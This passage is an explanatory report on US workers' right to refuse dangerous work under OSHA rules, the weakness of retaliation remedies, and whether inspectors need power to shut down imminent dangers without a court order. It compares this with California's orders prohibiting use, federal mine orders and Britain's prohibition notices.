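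Under OSHA's public guidance, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, the pipe layer should ask the foreman to fix the trench or assign other work, then say they won't enter the trench until someone corrects the hazard. Asking for other work matters because the rule protects only workers with no reasonable alternative. If the foreman offers a safe job at the surface, the pipe layer should take it.

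The pipe layer should also stay at the site until the foreman orders them to leave. If they leave earlier, the employer may claim that they quit. In *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, Garrahan (2016) told OSHA's investigators to treat such a departure as a firing if the refusal met the rule's conditions and the worker never told management they were quitting. Garrahan, who at the time ran OSHA's directorate for whistleblower retaliation complaints, wrote the memo to correct errors that investigators kept making.

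The Communications Workers of America, a union, gives its members similar advice in *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*. It adds that they should explain their reasons in front of a union steward or other workers, who can later confirm what they said.

A worker who complains before refusing also has a second claim, because Section 11(c) protects safety complaints even when the later refusal fails the test. Investigators sometimes overlooked this. In one of Garrahan's examples, a laborer's hands became infected after the employer provided the wrong protective equipment for handling solid waste. The laborer reported this, objected again when sent back to the same site, and was fired for insubordination. OSHA dismissed the case. Garrahan thought that the refusal probably failed the test but that the earlier complaints deserved their own investigation.

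### Whether there was time to call OSHA

The condition about time is hard to apply, partly because OSHA has described it in different ways. Under the regulation, there must be too little time to eliminate the danger through regular enforcement. Garrahan, following the Supreme Court's opinion in *Whirlpool*, describes the condition as too little time to tell OSHA about the danger. In OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, a summary of several laws, the condition is too little time for OSHA or another agency to inspect.

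A worker told to work under a crane with a fraying cable could phone OSHA in five minutes but might wait days for an inspector. Under Garrahan's version of the condition, the worker could lose the law's protection by refusing without making that call. Under the summary's version, the worker would meet the condition if no inspector could arrive before the next lift.

Some investigators had been dismissing complaints just because the worker had not called OSHA. Garrahan told them that the rule does not always require a call, and that they should find out whether the worker called and, if not, whether the worker had a reasonable chance to.

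Garrahan gave three examples of cases that OSHA had wrongly dismissed or not examined properly:

- A worker who handled lead-contaminated waste arrived to find a new type of protective suit, believed it was inadequate, and asked in vain for the old type. The employer fired the worker for refusing the usual duties.
- An employer told a laborer to drive a forklift, allegedly without any training, and fired the laborer for refusing about ten minutes later.
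- A pipefitter was welding inside a building when the power failed, and stopped work because it was dark.

Garrahan said the investigator should have checked whether the laborer had time to call OSHA, but did not say that ten minutes was too short. Most workers now carry a phone, so an employer can argue that there is nearly always time. The pipe layer's safest course is to call OSHA from the edge of the trench. A worker who refuses after an inspector has visited is in a stronger position, because OSHA's summary treats a completed inspection as satisfying the condition.

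OSHA is also inconsistent about how urgent the danger must be. In its public advice, it tells workers they must genuinely believe an "imminent danger" exists, but under Garrahan's checklist for investigators, the risk need not be "imminent". A cautious worker who has read only the public advice might do a job that the investigators would have let them refuse.

### What the employer may still do

If a pipe layer refuses to enter a dangerous trench, the foreman can fix the trench, offer the pipe layer other work or send someone else in. The pipe layer cannot stop the foreman from sending a replacement, and the regulation does not require the foreman to tell the replacement why the first pipe layer refused.

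The rule also protects only a refusal. A machine operator can step away from a dangerous press, but an operator who cuts the power to the whole production line would probably need some other legal protection. The rule does not cover people who are not in danger themselves, such as an engineer in a distant office who refuses to approve a faulty pressure vessel, even though that refusal may save lives on the factory floor.

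The pipe layer may also lose pay. *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), published in a Labor Department journal, interprets Stewart's *Whirlpool* opinion to mean that employers need not pay workers for the time they refuse to work. That reading may be slightly too broad, because the ban on discrimination still applies. If a company normally finds other tasks for people whose machine has broken down, sending only the worker who refused home without pay could count as discrimination.

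The two Whirlpool workers had a claim of this kind for their six hours' pay, and the Supreme Court left that claim to the trial court. Most accounts of the case end there, and it is unclear whether the men ever received the money. CWA tells its members not to expect pay for time they refuse to work unless their contract provides for it.

Finally, the employer can discipline a worker whose refusal fails any part of the test. In one of Garrahan's examples, a union hiring hall sent a worker to operate a large machine with many blind spots. The worker refused to run it without someone to watch for pedestrians, and the company pointed out that its other operators managed without one. The worker claimed that the company then stopped offering assignments, but OSHA dismissed the complaint because the fear was not reasonable. Nothing in Garrahan's account suggests bad faith, and the worker may just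 have been more careful than the others.

### From complaint to lawsuit

A worker has 30 days from the punishment to complain to OSHA. If the contractor fires the pipe layer on June 1, the deadline is July 1. A phone call is enough. Even so, *Death by inequality* (Rosenthal 2021), a paper for the left-leaning think tank the Economic Policy Institute, reports that OSHA dismisses a large proportion of complaints because they arrive late. Newer whistleblower laws generally allow up to 180 days.

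*Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, describes what happens after a worker files a complaint. An OSHA investigator checks that the complaint meets the basic legal requirements, asks the employer for its side and lets the worker reply. The investigator may interview witnesses and sometimes tries to arrange a settlement. If the evidence does not support the complaint, OSHA dismisses it, and the worker can ask the agency's whistleblower directorate to review that decision. If the evidence supports the complaint, OSHA sends the case to the Labor Department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue.

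The worker cannot sue under section 11(c). The Act directs the Secretary of Labor to investigate and, after finding a violation, to sue in federal district court, where a judge can order the employer to rehire the worker with back pay. The Act does not mention a suit by the worker, and in *Taylor v. Brighton Corp.* (1980) the Sixth Circuit declined to infer a right to bring one. This arrangement screens out weak claims and gives workers a free lawyer when the department takes their side, but a worker with a good claim can lose it because the department's lawyers are busy or cautious. Some state laws may offer another remedy.

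Rosenthal estimated that the department could take up to five years to file a suit, and that the case could take another two or three to reach trial. The Act gives the worker no right to return to the job in the meantime. A fired pipe layer would presumably have found other work or run out of money long before the trial.

### How often workers get a remedy

Few section 11(c) cases end with a finding that the employer broke the law. The OSHA figures below cover all retaliation cases under the section, including those about ordinary safety complaints. The federal fiscal year ends on September 30.

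| Fiscal year | Cases decided | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,757 | 20 | 490 | 870 | 377 |
| 2019 | 2,018 | 14 | 545 | 1,067 | 392 |
| 2020 | 2,137 | 20 | 624 | 1,082 | 411 |
| 2021 | 2,263 | 21 | 598 | 1,240 | 404 |
| 2022 | 2,094 | 18 | 511 | 1,157 | 408 |
| 2023 | 2,688 | 12 | 675 | 1,550 | 451 |

Over the six years, OSHA found merit in 105 of 12,957 cases, or less than 1 percent. Counting settlements as well gives a better measure of whether workers got anything, and raises the share to about 27 percent. But a settlement could range from reinstatement to a week's pay, and the figures do not show what workers received.

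These cases had also passed an initial screening, which only 41 percent of OSH Act retaliation complaints did from 2011 through 2013, according to a Bloomberg BNA study reported by National Law Review. Many complaints may be weak, so a low success rate does not prove that OSHA rejects good claims. But there is some reason to doubt its investigations. The Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80 percent of investigations in a year ending in 2009 missed at least one essential step, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. The audit also covered investigations under two other whistleblower laws.

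More recent figures combine all 25 whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces. In its 2027 budget request, OSHA told Congress that it received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases in fiscal 2025. Many of the other complaints were probably outside its authority. The average pending investigation was 151 days old, down from 187 a year earlier, after OSHA formed special teams to work through the oldest cases.

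OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. OSHA has proposed keeping 76 of those positions for section 11(c) and moving enforcement of the other 24 whistleblower laws to a new office. Section 11(c) would then have two-thirds of the staff and about 70 percent of the complaints, so the change alone seems unlikely to make investigations much faster.

### Fear of reprisal

Complaints to OSHA come only from workers willing to make them. To learn about the others, GAO, Congress's audit office, surveyed OSHA inspectors and their supervisors in May 1989. GAO's *Inspectors' Opinions on Improving OSHA Effectiveness* (1990) reports that 26 percent thought workers had little protection from reprisal when they reported violations. Only 16 percent thought workers were well protected, according to GAO's *Options for Improving Safety and Health in the Workplace* (1990). The respondents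 believed workers were even more pessimistic, with 46 percent saying that workers generally expected little protection.

The survey is old, and it measured inspectors' opinions, not what happened to workers. It also asked about reporting violations, but refusing an order is riskier because it confronts the supervisor directly and the worker must meet a stricter test. The inspectors blamed four problems that Congress has not fixed: the 30-day deadline, the need to sue in district court, the lack of any remedy while a case is pending, and unclear law on when workers may refuse.

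During the COVID-19 pandemic, many workers had to decide whether to take these risks. In April 2020 a California employer suspended a group of nurses who refused to care for infected patients without N95 masks, which filter the air better than surgical masks. A colleague had caught the disease while wearing a surgical mask. By the end of September, workers across the country had filed 3,041 retaliation complaints with OSHA about the virus. Rosenthal reports that the agency had closed half of them without a full investigation, opened cases on 653, and resolved 231 of those cases.

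It is hard to say how many of those workers could have relied on the refusal rule. The danger lasted for months, so most had time to phone OSHA, but a call might not have brought an inspector for weeks. Workers at the Maid-Rite meat plant waited 51 days for a visit and would have had a better argument under the summary's version of the time condition than under Garrahan's.

### Refusing together, and the stronger laws

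Workers who refuse as a group may not need the refusal rule, because the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists walked out of a bitterly cold shop in Baltimore after the furnace failed, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate them and held that it did not matter whether walking out was reasonable.

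Workers who leave a trench together could have a claim under the National Labor Relations Act even if their fear was mistaken. The OSH Act does not displace this protection. *National Labor Relations Board v. Tamara Foods, Inc* (Becker, 1982) upheld reinstatement and back pay for workers who had walked out over ammonia fumes, although they had never asked for their jobs back. Workers have 180 days to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, compared with 30 days to file a complaint with OSHA.

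This protection does not cover supervisors or farm workers, and it generally does not cover someone who acts alone and only for themselves. The employer cannot fire the group for walking out but may be able to hire permanent replacements. Unionized workers have often promised in their contract not to strike.

Under Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act, stopping work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" is not a strike, so it need not break a no-strike promise. But in *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974) the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger, so an honest fear is not enough. Workers under pressure have to choose among the laws that protect refusals, and *Employee Rights Under the LMR Act and OSH Act*, a law review article, calls the legal signals they receive "uncertain and occasionally inconsistent".

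Workers in some industries have a stronger right to refuse. Truck drivers can refuse to drive if they reasonably fear serious injury to themselves or the public, or if driving would break a federal safety rule. Miners need only a reasonable, good-faith belief that the task is unsafe. Miners fired for refusing can get their jobs back temporarily while their case is pending, and can bring their own case if the Secretary of Labor will not.

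Railroad and transit workers come closest to a shutdown power. The law protects them if they refuse to authorize the use of track, equipment or structures that present an imminent danger. A track inspector who withholds approval may therefore stop trains for everyone. The employer can overrule the inspector but cannot lawfully punish the refusal. Railroad workers can also bring a retaliation case in federal court themselves if the Labor Department takes too long.

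### Evidence of misuse

Employers have long worried, as Whirlpool did, that workers would use safety as a pretext for refusing work. The worry is reasonable, because a crew in a pay dispute could claim that a machine it has run for years is too dangerous to operate, and the employer would lose production while it argued about the crew's motives.

Nobody seems to have counted how often workers misuse the right to refuse. The closest figures are from Garrahan, who reports that OSHA closed 165 section 11(c) complaints in fiscal 2014 and 138 in fiscal 2015 because the worker's refusal did not meet the rule's conditions. These were less than 4 percent of the section 11(c) complaints OSHA closed without a full case. They are weak evidence of misuse because a worker acting in good faith can fail to meet the conditions by misjudging the danger or not calling OSHA. Garrahan also suspected that investigators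 had closed some of the complaints wrongly.

The figures also leave out refusals that never led to a complaint, including bad-faith refusals that an employer tolerated to avoid trouble. Still, widespread abuse of the federal rule seems unlikely because workers who refuse risk their pay and jobs. Group walkouts are easier to misuse, since the workers do not have to show that their fear was reasonable.

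### Where a refusal can replace a shutdown order

If everyone in a trench climbs out, the work stops within minutes. Even an inspector with the power to shut down the site would take longer, because someone would first have to call them there. Refusal works best when the danger is obvious, the crew agrees about it and the employer cannot easily find other workers.

The right to refuse works much worse when the danger is a gas nobody can smell, or when workers don't know their rights. About a third of the inspectors in the 1989 survey thought few if any workers knew them. The right also depends on workers being able to risk their jobs, and Rosenthal points out that some of the most vulnerable and lowest-paid workers hold many of the most dangerous jobs. An inspector's order would protect them without any of them having to defy the foreman.

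Workers' refusal can sometimes stop a dangerous job for a few hours, but it is a poor substitute for a shutdown order when the employer is determined to continue. If a crew refuses to enter a trench, the contractor could bring in a new crew the next morning, and OSHA would still need a judge to keep them out.

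## Whether the court route is too slow

Critics of section 13, including most of the OSHA inspectors whom GAO surveyed in 1989, argue that a judge's order comes too late. Workers stay exposed while government lawyers prepare a petition. Employers who know that an inspector cannot stop the work also have less reason to comply at once, so even dangers that never reach a court may last longer.

Time passes before an inspector reaches the site, while the inspector tries to persuade the employer to act, and while the department obtains a court order. A shutdown power would remove the wait for an order and might shorten the time spent persuading the employer. It would not bring inspectors to the site sooner, and many workers die from dangers no inspector had seen.

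### Before an inspector arrives

Joseph Dear (1994), then the head of OSHA, told a House subcommittee that the most dangerous operation of the day on a building site may last only 45 minutes. OSHA may arrive after the work is finished, too late for either an inspector or a judge to stop it.

Some of the deadliest workplaces have had no inspection. In September 1991, a fire at a North Carolina chicken processing plant killed 25 workers, largely because someone locked the fire doors. Neither OSHA nor the state had ever inspected the plant, according to GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1994), a review of federal and state safety programs. An inspector who found the doors locked could probably have had them opened in minutes by asking.

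The plant was not unusual in this respect. A Senate committee report from the 1999–2000 U.S. Congress cited an Associated Press finding that three quarters of worksites with serious accidents in 1994 and 1995 had received no OSHA inspection that decade. The committee was promoting a bill to bring in private safety consultants, so it had a reason to stress how little OSHA could cover, but the finding fits the small number of inspectors.

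Some employers also turn inspectors away. GAO estimated from a survey of inspectors that employers refused entry at least 1,092 times in fiscal 1988, or in roughly 2 percent of inspections. Most of those visits probably had nothing to do with an imminent danger. Even with the power to stop work, the inspectors would still have needed a warrant to enter.

### What the inspectors reported

The 1989 survey is more useful on what happens after an inspector finds a danger. GAO mailed questionnaires to all 155 of OSHA's field supervisors and to a random third of its compliance officers, the staff who visit workplaces. Of these 477 people, 386 replied, and GAO used the answers of the 336 who had carried out or supervised inspections in fiscal 1988. GAO reported a margin of error of 7 percentage points or less. It did not survey inspectors who worked for state programs, so nobody in the sample was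 using a shutdown power at the time.

In response to one question, 53 percent strongly agreed and 27 percent agreed that inspectors facing an imminent danger should be able to shut down operations without a court order. Ten percent were undecided, and 10 percent disagreed. GAO noted no significant difference between compliance officers and supervisors, although supervisors would presumably have to answer for mistaken orders.

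This is strong support, but inspectors wanted more of almost every enforcement tool. Ninety-six percent thought OSHA needed more inspectors, and 76 percent thought the maximum fines were too low. In written comments, 29 inspectors suggested closing operations over serious violations even when no danger was imminent, which is close to what employers had feared in 1970. The question also didn't specify who would approve a shutdown or how an employer could challenge it. Twenty-six percent of inspectors said OSHA had trained them poorly or very inadequately to recognize imminent dangers, which is a reason to be cautious about letting each of them order shutdowns alone.

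The head of OSHA at the time objected that some of the opinions in the survey reflected "an institutional state of mind" that might have changed since. GAO accepted that OSHA had improved in some ways, but pointed out that inspectors still could not shut down an operation without a court order.

The inspectors' experiences are better evidence than their preferences. GAO estimated from their answers that they had found it necessary to remove workers from an imminent danger about 2,130 times in fiscal 1988. The sampling error was plus or minus 976, so the true number could have been from about 1,150 to 3,100. The inspectors were also recalling events from eight to nineteen months earlier. By their account, employers corrected about 2,100 of the dangers without a court order.

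Most corrections seem to have been quick. The survey asked how long, on average, workers had remained at risk after the inspector discovered the danger, and 270 people answered:

| Average time at risk | Share of inspectors |
|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 71% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 13% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 6% |
| More than 8 hours | 10% |

These are shares of inspectors, so an inspector who had seen one danger counts as much as one who had seen twenty. An average can also hide a very long case among several short ones.

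Court proceedings can't have caused most of the long delays, because hardly any of the dangers reached a court. GAO did not break the delays down by cause. Some hazards may have been hard to fix, and some employers may have argued all day. A shutdown order would have helped a crew that had to keep working next to the hazard while the employer argued. It would have added nothing where the employer had cleared the area and was waiting for a part, though inspectors would probably not have counted those workers as still at risk.

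When asked whether anyone had been hurt or killed while OSHA was getting a danger corrected, four survey respondents said yes. In its main report on OSHA, GAO wrote only that inspectors had reported injuries during this period, which could suggest a larger number. There were probably more cases than those four people knew of, since most compliance officers were not in the sample, but four answers are too few for a national estimate. We also can't tell from them how many of the injuries were fatal, or whether any happened after an employer had refused to act. A worker hurt ten minutes after the inspector arrived might have been hurt even if OSHA did not need a court order.

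### Whether employers would yield sooner

The strongest argument for a shutdown power may be its effect on employers who never receive an order. An Alaska official told GAO that employers there often corrected a serious hazard immediately because they knew the inspector could stop the operation. This is one official's opinion of their own program, but the reasoning is sound, because an employer who expects to lose a dispute with the inspector has little reason to prolong it.

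If a shutdown power made employers act even slightly sooner, that could matter more than the time spent in court. Suppose each of the 2,100 employers in the survey had acted half an hour sooner, which would have removed 1,050 hours of danger across all the sites. If the remaining 30 cases had each taken a full day in court, skipping court would have removed only 720 hours. The half hour and the day are invented, and nobody knows whether the 30 cases went to court, but the example shows why counting petitions is a poor way to judge the court route.

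The threat of court should work better on long jobs than on short ones. A contractor whose trench will stay open for a month gains perhaps a day of work by defying the inspector before facing a judge, while one who needs only until evening can finish the job before a judge hears the case.

In the early 1990s some members of Congress tried to change this calculation without letting inspectors close workplaces. GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1992) compares OSHA's procedures with a proposed reform bill that would have kept the court order and added large fines for employers who refused to act. A successor, H.R. 1280, came before Congress in 1993, but neither bill became law.

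Under H.R. 1280, the Secretary would ask the employer to fix an imminent danger or move the workers away. If the employer refused, the Secretary would immediately post a tag or similar warning where workers would see it, and only the Secretary could remove it. The employer would owe between $10,000 and $50,000 for each day that anyone remained exposed, unless the Review Commission later decided that the danger did not meet the bill's definition. The maximum fine for an ordinary serious violation was then $7,000.

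The tag would also have protected workers who refused the tagged task, removing much of the risk of relying on the refusal rule. The pipe layer in the trench would no longer have had to show that the fear was reasonable or that there was no time to call OSHA, because an official would already have identified the danger.

The employer could still have kept working. A contractor facing a large penalty for reopening a road late might have decided to pay one day's fine instead. But the bill partly addressed the 1970 objection that one official could close a business, because the official could only fine the employer for staying open, and an independent body could cancel the fine.

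H.R. 1280 would also have dealt with slower dangers, such as the crane with the fraying cable. It defined an imminent danger as one that could be expected to kill or seriously harm someone "if not corrected immediately", so a cable that should hold for weeks might not have qualified. But an employer cited for a serious violation would have had to start correcting the violation as soon as it received the citation, even if it contested the citation, unless the Review Commission granted a delay. OSHA would therefore have had much less need for an injunction against the crane's owner.

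Dear supported this change, telling the subcommittee that contests could last several years. He endorsed the main elements of the bill and discussed its enforcement provisions at length, but he did not mention the section on imminent dangers, which was evidently not OSHA's priority.

### How long an order takes

Daniels predicted in 1970 that the department could get an order in minutes. Twenty years later, the only estimate GAO reported was the regional official's figure of 24 hours.

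GAO gave this estimate in a single sentence and did not explain whether the 24 hours began when the inspector found the danger or when the lawyers filed the petition. The starting point matters a great deal because, in the trench example, the government's own phone calls and paperwork took longer than the judge did. It is also unclear how many cases the official had in mind. If the department's later count of three section 13 petitions in fifty years is even roughly right, no regional official in 1990 could have had much experience to generalize from.

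GAO also asked OSHA how long it took to get imminent dangers corrected, but OSHA could not provide any data. When GAO returned to the subject in 1994, it could not find a suitable source showing how often inspectors found imminent dangers, how quickly they persuaded employers to act, or how quickly courts issued orders.

The earlier survey gave figures on the first two of these points, but GAO did not rely on them here. That was reasonable, because the estimate of 2,130 dangers had a sampling error almost half its size and depended on respondents' memories. By then, ten states had given their programs a shutdown power, and state officials praised it. GAO still concluded that it had too little information to judge how important the power would be for OSHA, and recommended that OSHA assess whether it needed more authority.

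In 1990 GAO listed a shutdown power among its options for improving the law. Four years later it was somewhat more cautious and asked for a study first.

### OSHA's answer

OSHA agreed to consider the question as part of its work on the reform bill. GAO later noted in its record of recommendations that OSHA officials "believe they have sufficient authority to protect workers during imminent danger situations", and it marked the recommendation as implemented.

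The entry is undated but refers to the Congress of 1995–96. It gives no figures and mentions no study of delays, injuries or refusals, so the answer it records rests on the officials' belief. They may have had good grounds for it, since the survey suggests that nearly all employers complied without a court order. But in 1990 the agency could not tell auditors how long corrections took. Unless it had since begun to keep track, it had little basis for being sure that corrections were fast enough.

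Politics may also have affected the answer. In the same entry, OSHA officials said they still wanted to cover state and local government workers but were not pursuing it because that Congress offered little support. A request for power to close businesses would presumably have fared no better. But the officials did not give this reason, even though they could have said they wanted the power and could not get it, as they did about coverage.

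### What the rarity of petitions means

Three petitions in fifty years is very few, even if the threat of court works well. The survey gives some support to the view that it does, and petitions should be rare if employers nearly always give way to a warning. But suppose 1988 was a typical year and one employer in a hundred refused to act. That would be about 21 refusals a year, or more than 1,000 over fifty years. Either employers obeyed far more reliably than that, or the department did not pursue most refusals. It would be surprising if fewer than one employer in a thousand resisted an official who had no power to stop the work. However, some of the dangers that inspectors remembered may not have met the legal definition, and the department's count of petitions may be incomplete.

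The arithmetic makes it likely that some employers refused and never faced a petition, but it does not show why. The job may have ended first, the area director may have judged the evidence too weak, or the lawyers may have thought a citation would be enough. In the ALJ roofing case, the delay of more than two years came before the petition, so a faster judge would not have shortened it. An inspector with the power to shut down work could have stopped an unsafe roofing job on the day of a visit, though the order might not have applied at the crew's next house.

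Even by the 24-hour estimate, the court route is too slow for jobs that finish within a day. For dangers that last longer, the department's apparent reluctance to go to court is a bigger problem than a day's wait. The number of workers hurt by either problem is unknown.

OSHA could find out fairly cheaply whether the court route is too slow. For each imminent danger, an inspector would need to record when the complaint arrived, when the visit began, when the employer heard the warning and when the last worker left the area. The record should also show whether the inspector recommended going to court and, if nobody filed a petition, why not. OSHA's officials would have been right if employers nearly always cleared the area within minutes and kept it clear, but the critics would be right if the files contained many refusals that ended only because the work was finished, or many posted warnings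 that senior officials had removed while the danger remained.

The most important thing to check would be how many workers died after an inspector had warned the employer but before anyone had stopped the work. OSHA could count these deaths by comparing its inspection files with the reports employers must make when a worker dies. A few such deaths each year would be a strong argument for a shutdown power. If there were almost none, the case for that power would depend mainly on whether employers comply faster when an inspector can close the site. Answering that would require similar records from the states where inspectors have this power.

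## Places where inspectors can stop work without a judge

Federal mine inspectors and safety inspectors in Britain and several states have the power that Congress refused OSHA. They can stop dangerous work first and defend the decision afterward. Nobody seems to have measured whether employers comply faster where inspectors have this power. But experience in those places helps test the main prediction that opponents made in 1970, that inspectors would abuse it.

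### Which states allow it

A state plan must be at least as effective as OSHA's program, but it can go further. In the early 1990s, 21 states ran plans that covered private employers. GAO reported in 1994 that ten of them could shut down a dangerous operation without going to court: Alaska, California, Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Oregon, Tennessee, Vermont and Washington. Inspectors could give the order alone in seven of these states but needed a supervisor's approval in Michigan, Nevada and Vermont.

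The count of ten may not be exact. GAO relied on what OSHA and state officials told it and did not analyze every state's law, and in 1992 it had put the number at "at least eight".

The same 21 states still run such plans. California, Oregon and Washington still have their shutdown powers. Washington's inspectors can issue an "order of immediate restraint" when a violation creates a substantial probability of death or serious harm, and Oregon's can post a red warning notice that forbids people to use the equipment. The other seven states have probably kept their powers too, since few legislators would want to defend removing one, but this is a guess.

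Ten is far fewer than the 36 states that Daniels told the House had shutdown laws in 1970. But the OSH Act displaced most state enforcement in states without an approved plan. Ohio and Texas, for example, have no plan, so they could not keep sending their own inspectors to close private factories over hazards that OSHA regulates. Even if Daniels's figure was right, the drop does not show that states came to regret the power.

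### California's order prohibiting use

California's version is called an order prohibiting use. The agency that issues it is the state's Division of Occupational Safety and Health, or Cal/OSHA.

Section 6325 of the California Labor Code requires Cal/OSHA to act when, in its opinion, a workplace or piece of equipment is an imminent hazard to employees because it is in a dangerous condition, badly guarded or dangerously placed. Cal/OSHA must forbid people to enter the place or use the equipment and attach a conspicuous notice. This applies even if the employer has not refused to fix the problem.

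Eshleman complained in 1970 that the House bill set no objective standard for a shutdown. The same complaint could apply to this section, which does not define an imminent hazard and depends on the agency's opinion.

The section lets Cal/OSHA close only the immediate area of the hazard. An inspector who finds one press without a guard can stop that press but not the factory. GAO made a similar point about shutdown powers in general, noting that an order may affect just one machine with a missing guard.

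In 2016, inspectors ordered three cabinet makers in San Diego County to stop using unguarded saws, according to Hispanic PR Wire's *Labor Enforcement Task Force Cites Three Companies in San Diego County* (2016). Another state agency issued stop-work orders to two of the shops because they had no insurance for injured workers. California officials can therefore halt a business over a missing insurance policy, which is much less urgent than an unguarded saw.

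Other orders have been broader. Cal/OSHA told three firms that they could not resume operations until they adequately protected workers from heat, as Thompson reported in *Cal/OSHA Making More Use Of OPUs For Heat Illness Enforcement*. Heat can affect a whole field or building site, so limiting the order to the hazardous area does little to protect the employer. From 2021 through 2023, the law also expressly covered workplaces where COVID-19 was an imminent hazard. A California inspector who found the conditions that the Maid-Rite workers described could have stopped the work without asking a court, but would still have had to visit and agree that the hazard was imminent.

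Only a Cal/OSHA representative may remove the notice, and only after the employer has made the place or equipment safe. Until then, people may enter with the agency's knowledge and permission, but only to eliminate the danger. This exception is narrower than the ones in section 13 of the OSH Act. A crew could install supports in a trench, but section 6325 does not mention workers who need to keep a glass furnace hot. Cal/OSHA might be able to avoid this problem by leaving the furnace controls outside the closed area.

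An employer who disagrees with the order can ask for a hearing, which Cal/OSHA must hold within 24 hours of the request under section 6327 of the California Labor Code. This answers Erlenborn's worry that an employer would not know where to go to challenge an inspector's order. It does less for members who wanted an independent judge, because the agency that issued the order also holds the hearing.

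If the trench described earlier were in California, the inspector would attach the notice when the foreman refused to clear it at 9:45 on Tuesday, and nobody could then lawfully work in it. If the contractor asked for a hearing at 10:30, Cal/OSHA would have to hold one by 10:30 on Wednesday. The road would not reopen by 6:00 on Tuesday, and if the inspector were wrong about the soil, the contractor would have lost a day unnecessarily.

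If the 24-hour estimate for a federal court order is right, workers under OSHA may have to wait about a day for dangerous work to be stopped, while a California employer may have to wait about as long with the work already stopped. California's arrangement is clearly better for a trench that could collapse, since a contractor can recover from losing a day. The choice would be harder if a day's closure could ruin a business or if inspectors were often wrong.

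Under section 6326 of the California Labor Code, anyone who enters the closed area or uses the equipment before it is safe, or who removes the notice without permission, commits a misdemeanor. The maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine, a year in the county jail, or both. The section dates from 1973, and $1,000 is now too little to deter a contractor who faces a large penalty for finishing late, so the threat of jail probably matters more.

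The words "every person" also seem to include workers. A pipe layer who obeys the foreman and climbs back into the trench could in theory be prosecuted along with the foreman. Prosecutors would have little reason to charge the pipe layer, but a nervous worker can cite the rule when refusing to go back in. Under the federal system, the same worker has to argue that the danger justifies refusing.

### Asking a supervisor first

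In Nevada, the inspector recommends an order, and the head of the state program decides whether to issue it. The Senate's Williams bill, as it came out of committee in 1970, would have worked much the same way.

OSHA inspectors already have to call the area director for permission to post their non-binding notice. If Congress gave OSHA a power like Nevada's, an inspector might need only a similar call to post a binding one. Most of the four hours of consultation and paperwork in the trench example would disappear, because nobody would have to prepare a petition.

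A supervisor can catch a mistake by an inexperienced or badly trained inspector, and has some distance from an argument at the site. But the supervisor has not seen the trench and has to rely mostly on what the inspector says. The supervisor may also be harder to reach than the inspector, though a well-connected employer may find the supervisor easier to call.

GAO's reports do not compare Michigan, Nevada and Vermont with the other seven states, so it is unclear whether those three issued fewer mistaken orders or whether workers there got hurt while inspectors waited for approval.

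### How often inspectors use the power

In 1990, GAO looked for signs that inspectors abused the power to stop work, using figures from the federal mine safety agency and California. In fiscal 1988, federal mine inspectors used their shutdown power for imminent danger about 1,200 times in 97,217 inspections. In fiscal 1987, California's inspectors used their power 72 times in about 18,600 inspections. GAO described both rates as about 1 percent and concluded that there was "little evidence" inspectors would abuse the power.

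Mine inspectors used the power about three times as often per inspection as California's inspectors did. They issued one order for every 81 inspections (1.2 percent), compared with one for every 258 in California (0.4 percent).

Mines were much more dangerous than most workplaces, so that difference does not mean that mine inspectors were more careless. The danger was also probably one reason Congress treated mines differently. The law also gives a mine inspector less choice. Under section 107(a) of the mine safety law, as the federal mine safety agency, MSHA, quotes it, an inspector who finds an imminent danger "shall" determine the extent of the dangerous area and order people out. The inspector must do this even when the mine's managers cooperate, so many of the 1,200 orders may have involved no dispute.

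California's rate looks low compared with how often OSHA's own inspectors recalled finding imminent dangers in fiscal 1988. They recalled about 2,130, and GAO's survey figures on refused entry imply that OSHA carried out roughly 55,000 inspections that year, which gives a rate of about 4 percent. The estimate is rough, but even its lower end, around 2 percent, is five times the rate at which California's inspectors issued orders.

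California's inspectors, like OSHA's, may usually have got the employer to fix the problem by asking, and issued orders only in the remaining cases. That is more likely than California's workplaces being five times safer. The two groups of inspectors may also have meant different things by an imminent danger. Either way, California's inspectors do not seem to have issued an order whenever they were worried.

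Section 6330 of the California Labor Code requires the state to report each year on Cal/OSHA's inspections, citations, penalties and appeals, but a current statewide count of orders prohibiting use is hard to find. The best recent number comes from the Labor Enforcement Task Force (LETF), a team of inspectors from several state agencies that looks for businesses breaking labor, tax and safety laws. *LETF Fiscal Year 2017 2018 Highlights* reports that Cal/OSHA issued 26 such orders as part of the task force's work that year.

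Cal/OSHA did 6,742 inspections in fiscal 2023, barely a third of the 1987 number (OSHA, 2024). At the 1987 rate, that many inspections would produce about 26 orders statewide. If the state did roughly as many inspections in 2017–18, the task force alone issued as many orders as all of California's inspectors together would have issued at the 1987 rate. Inspectors therefore probably use the power more readily than they did in the 1980s, which could be because they now target worse employers. The task force found that 93 percent of the businesses it inspected were breaking at least one labor law.

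Staff shortages also hold down the number of orders, because inspectors have to visit a workplace to tag a machine. CalMatters (2025) reported that nearly a third of Cal/OSHA's 800-odd positions were vacant in 2024, and that a state audit found the agency had skipped visits its own managers agreed were probably warranted.

MSHA publishes a list of the imminent danger orders it has issued at mines since July 2010, so readers can count recent ones. The agency's more prominent total for fiscal 2025, more than 87,000 citations and orders at 12,568 mines, is less helpful because it combines routine citations with orders that close part of a mine.

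### Britain's prohibition notices

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gave inspectors a broader power than the one Congress had refused OSHA four years earlier. An inspector can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls an activity if the inspector believes it involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The notice can take effect immediately, and no judge or supervisor has to approve it. Breaking it is a crime that can bring an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison.

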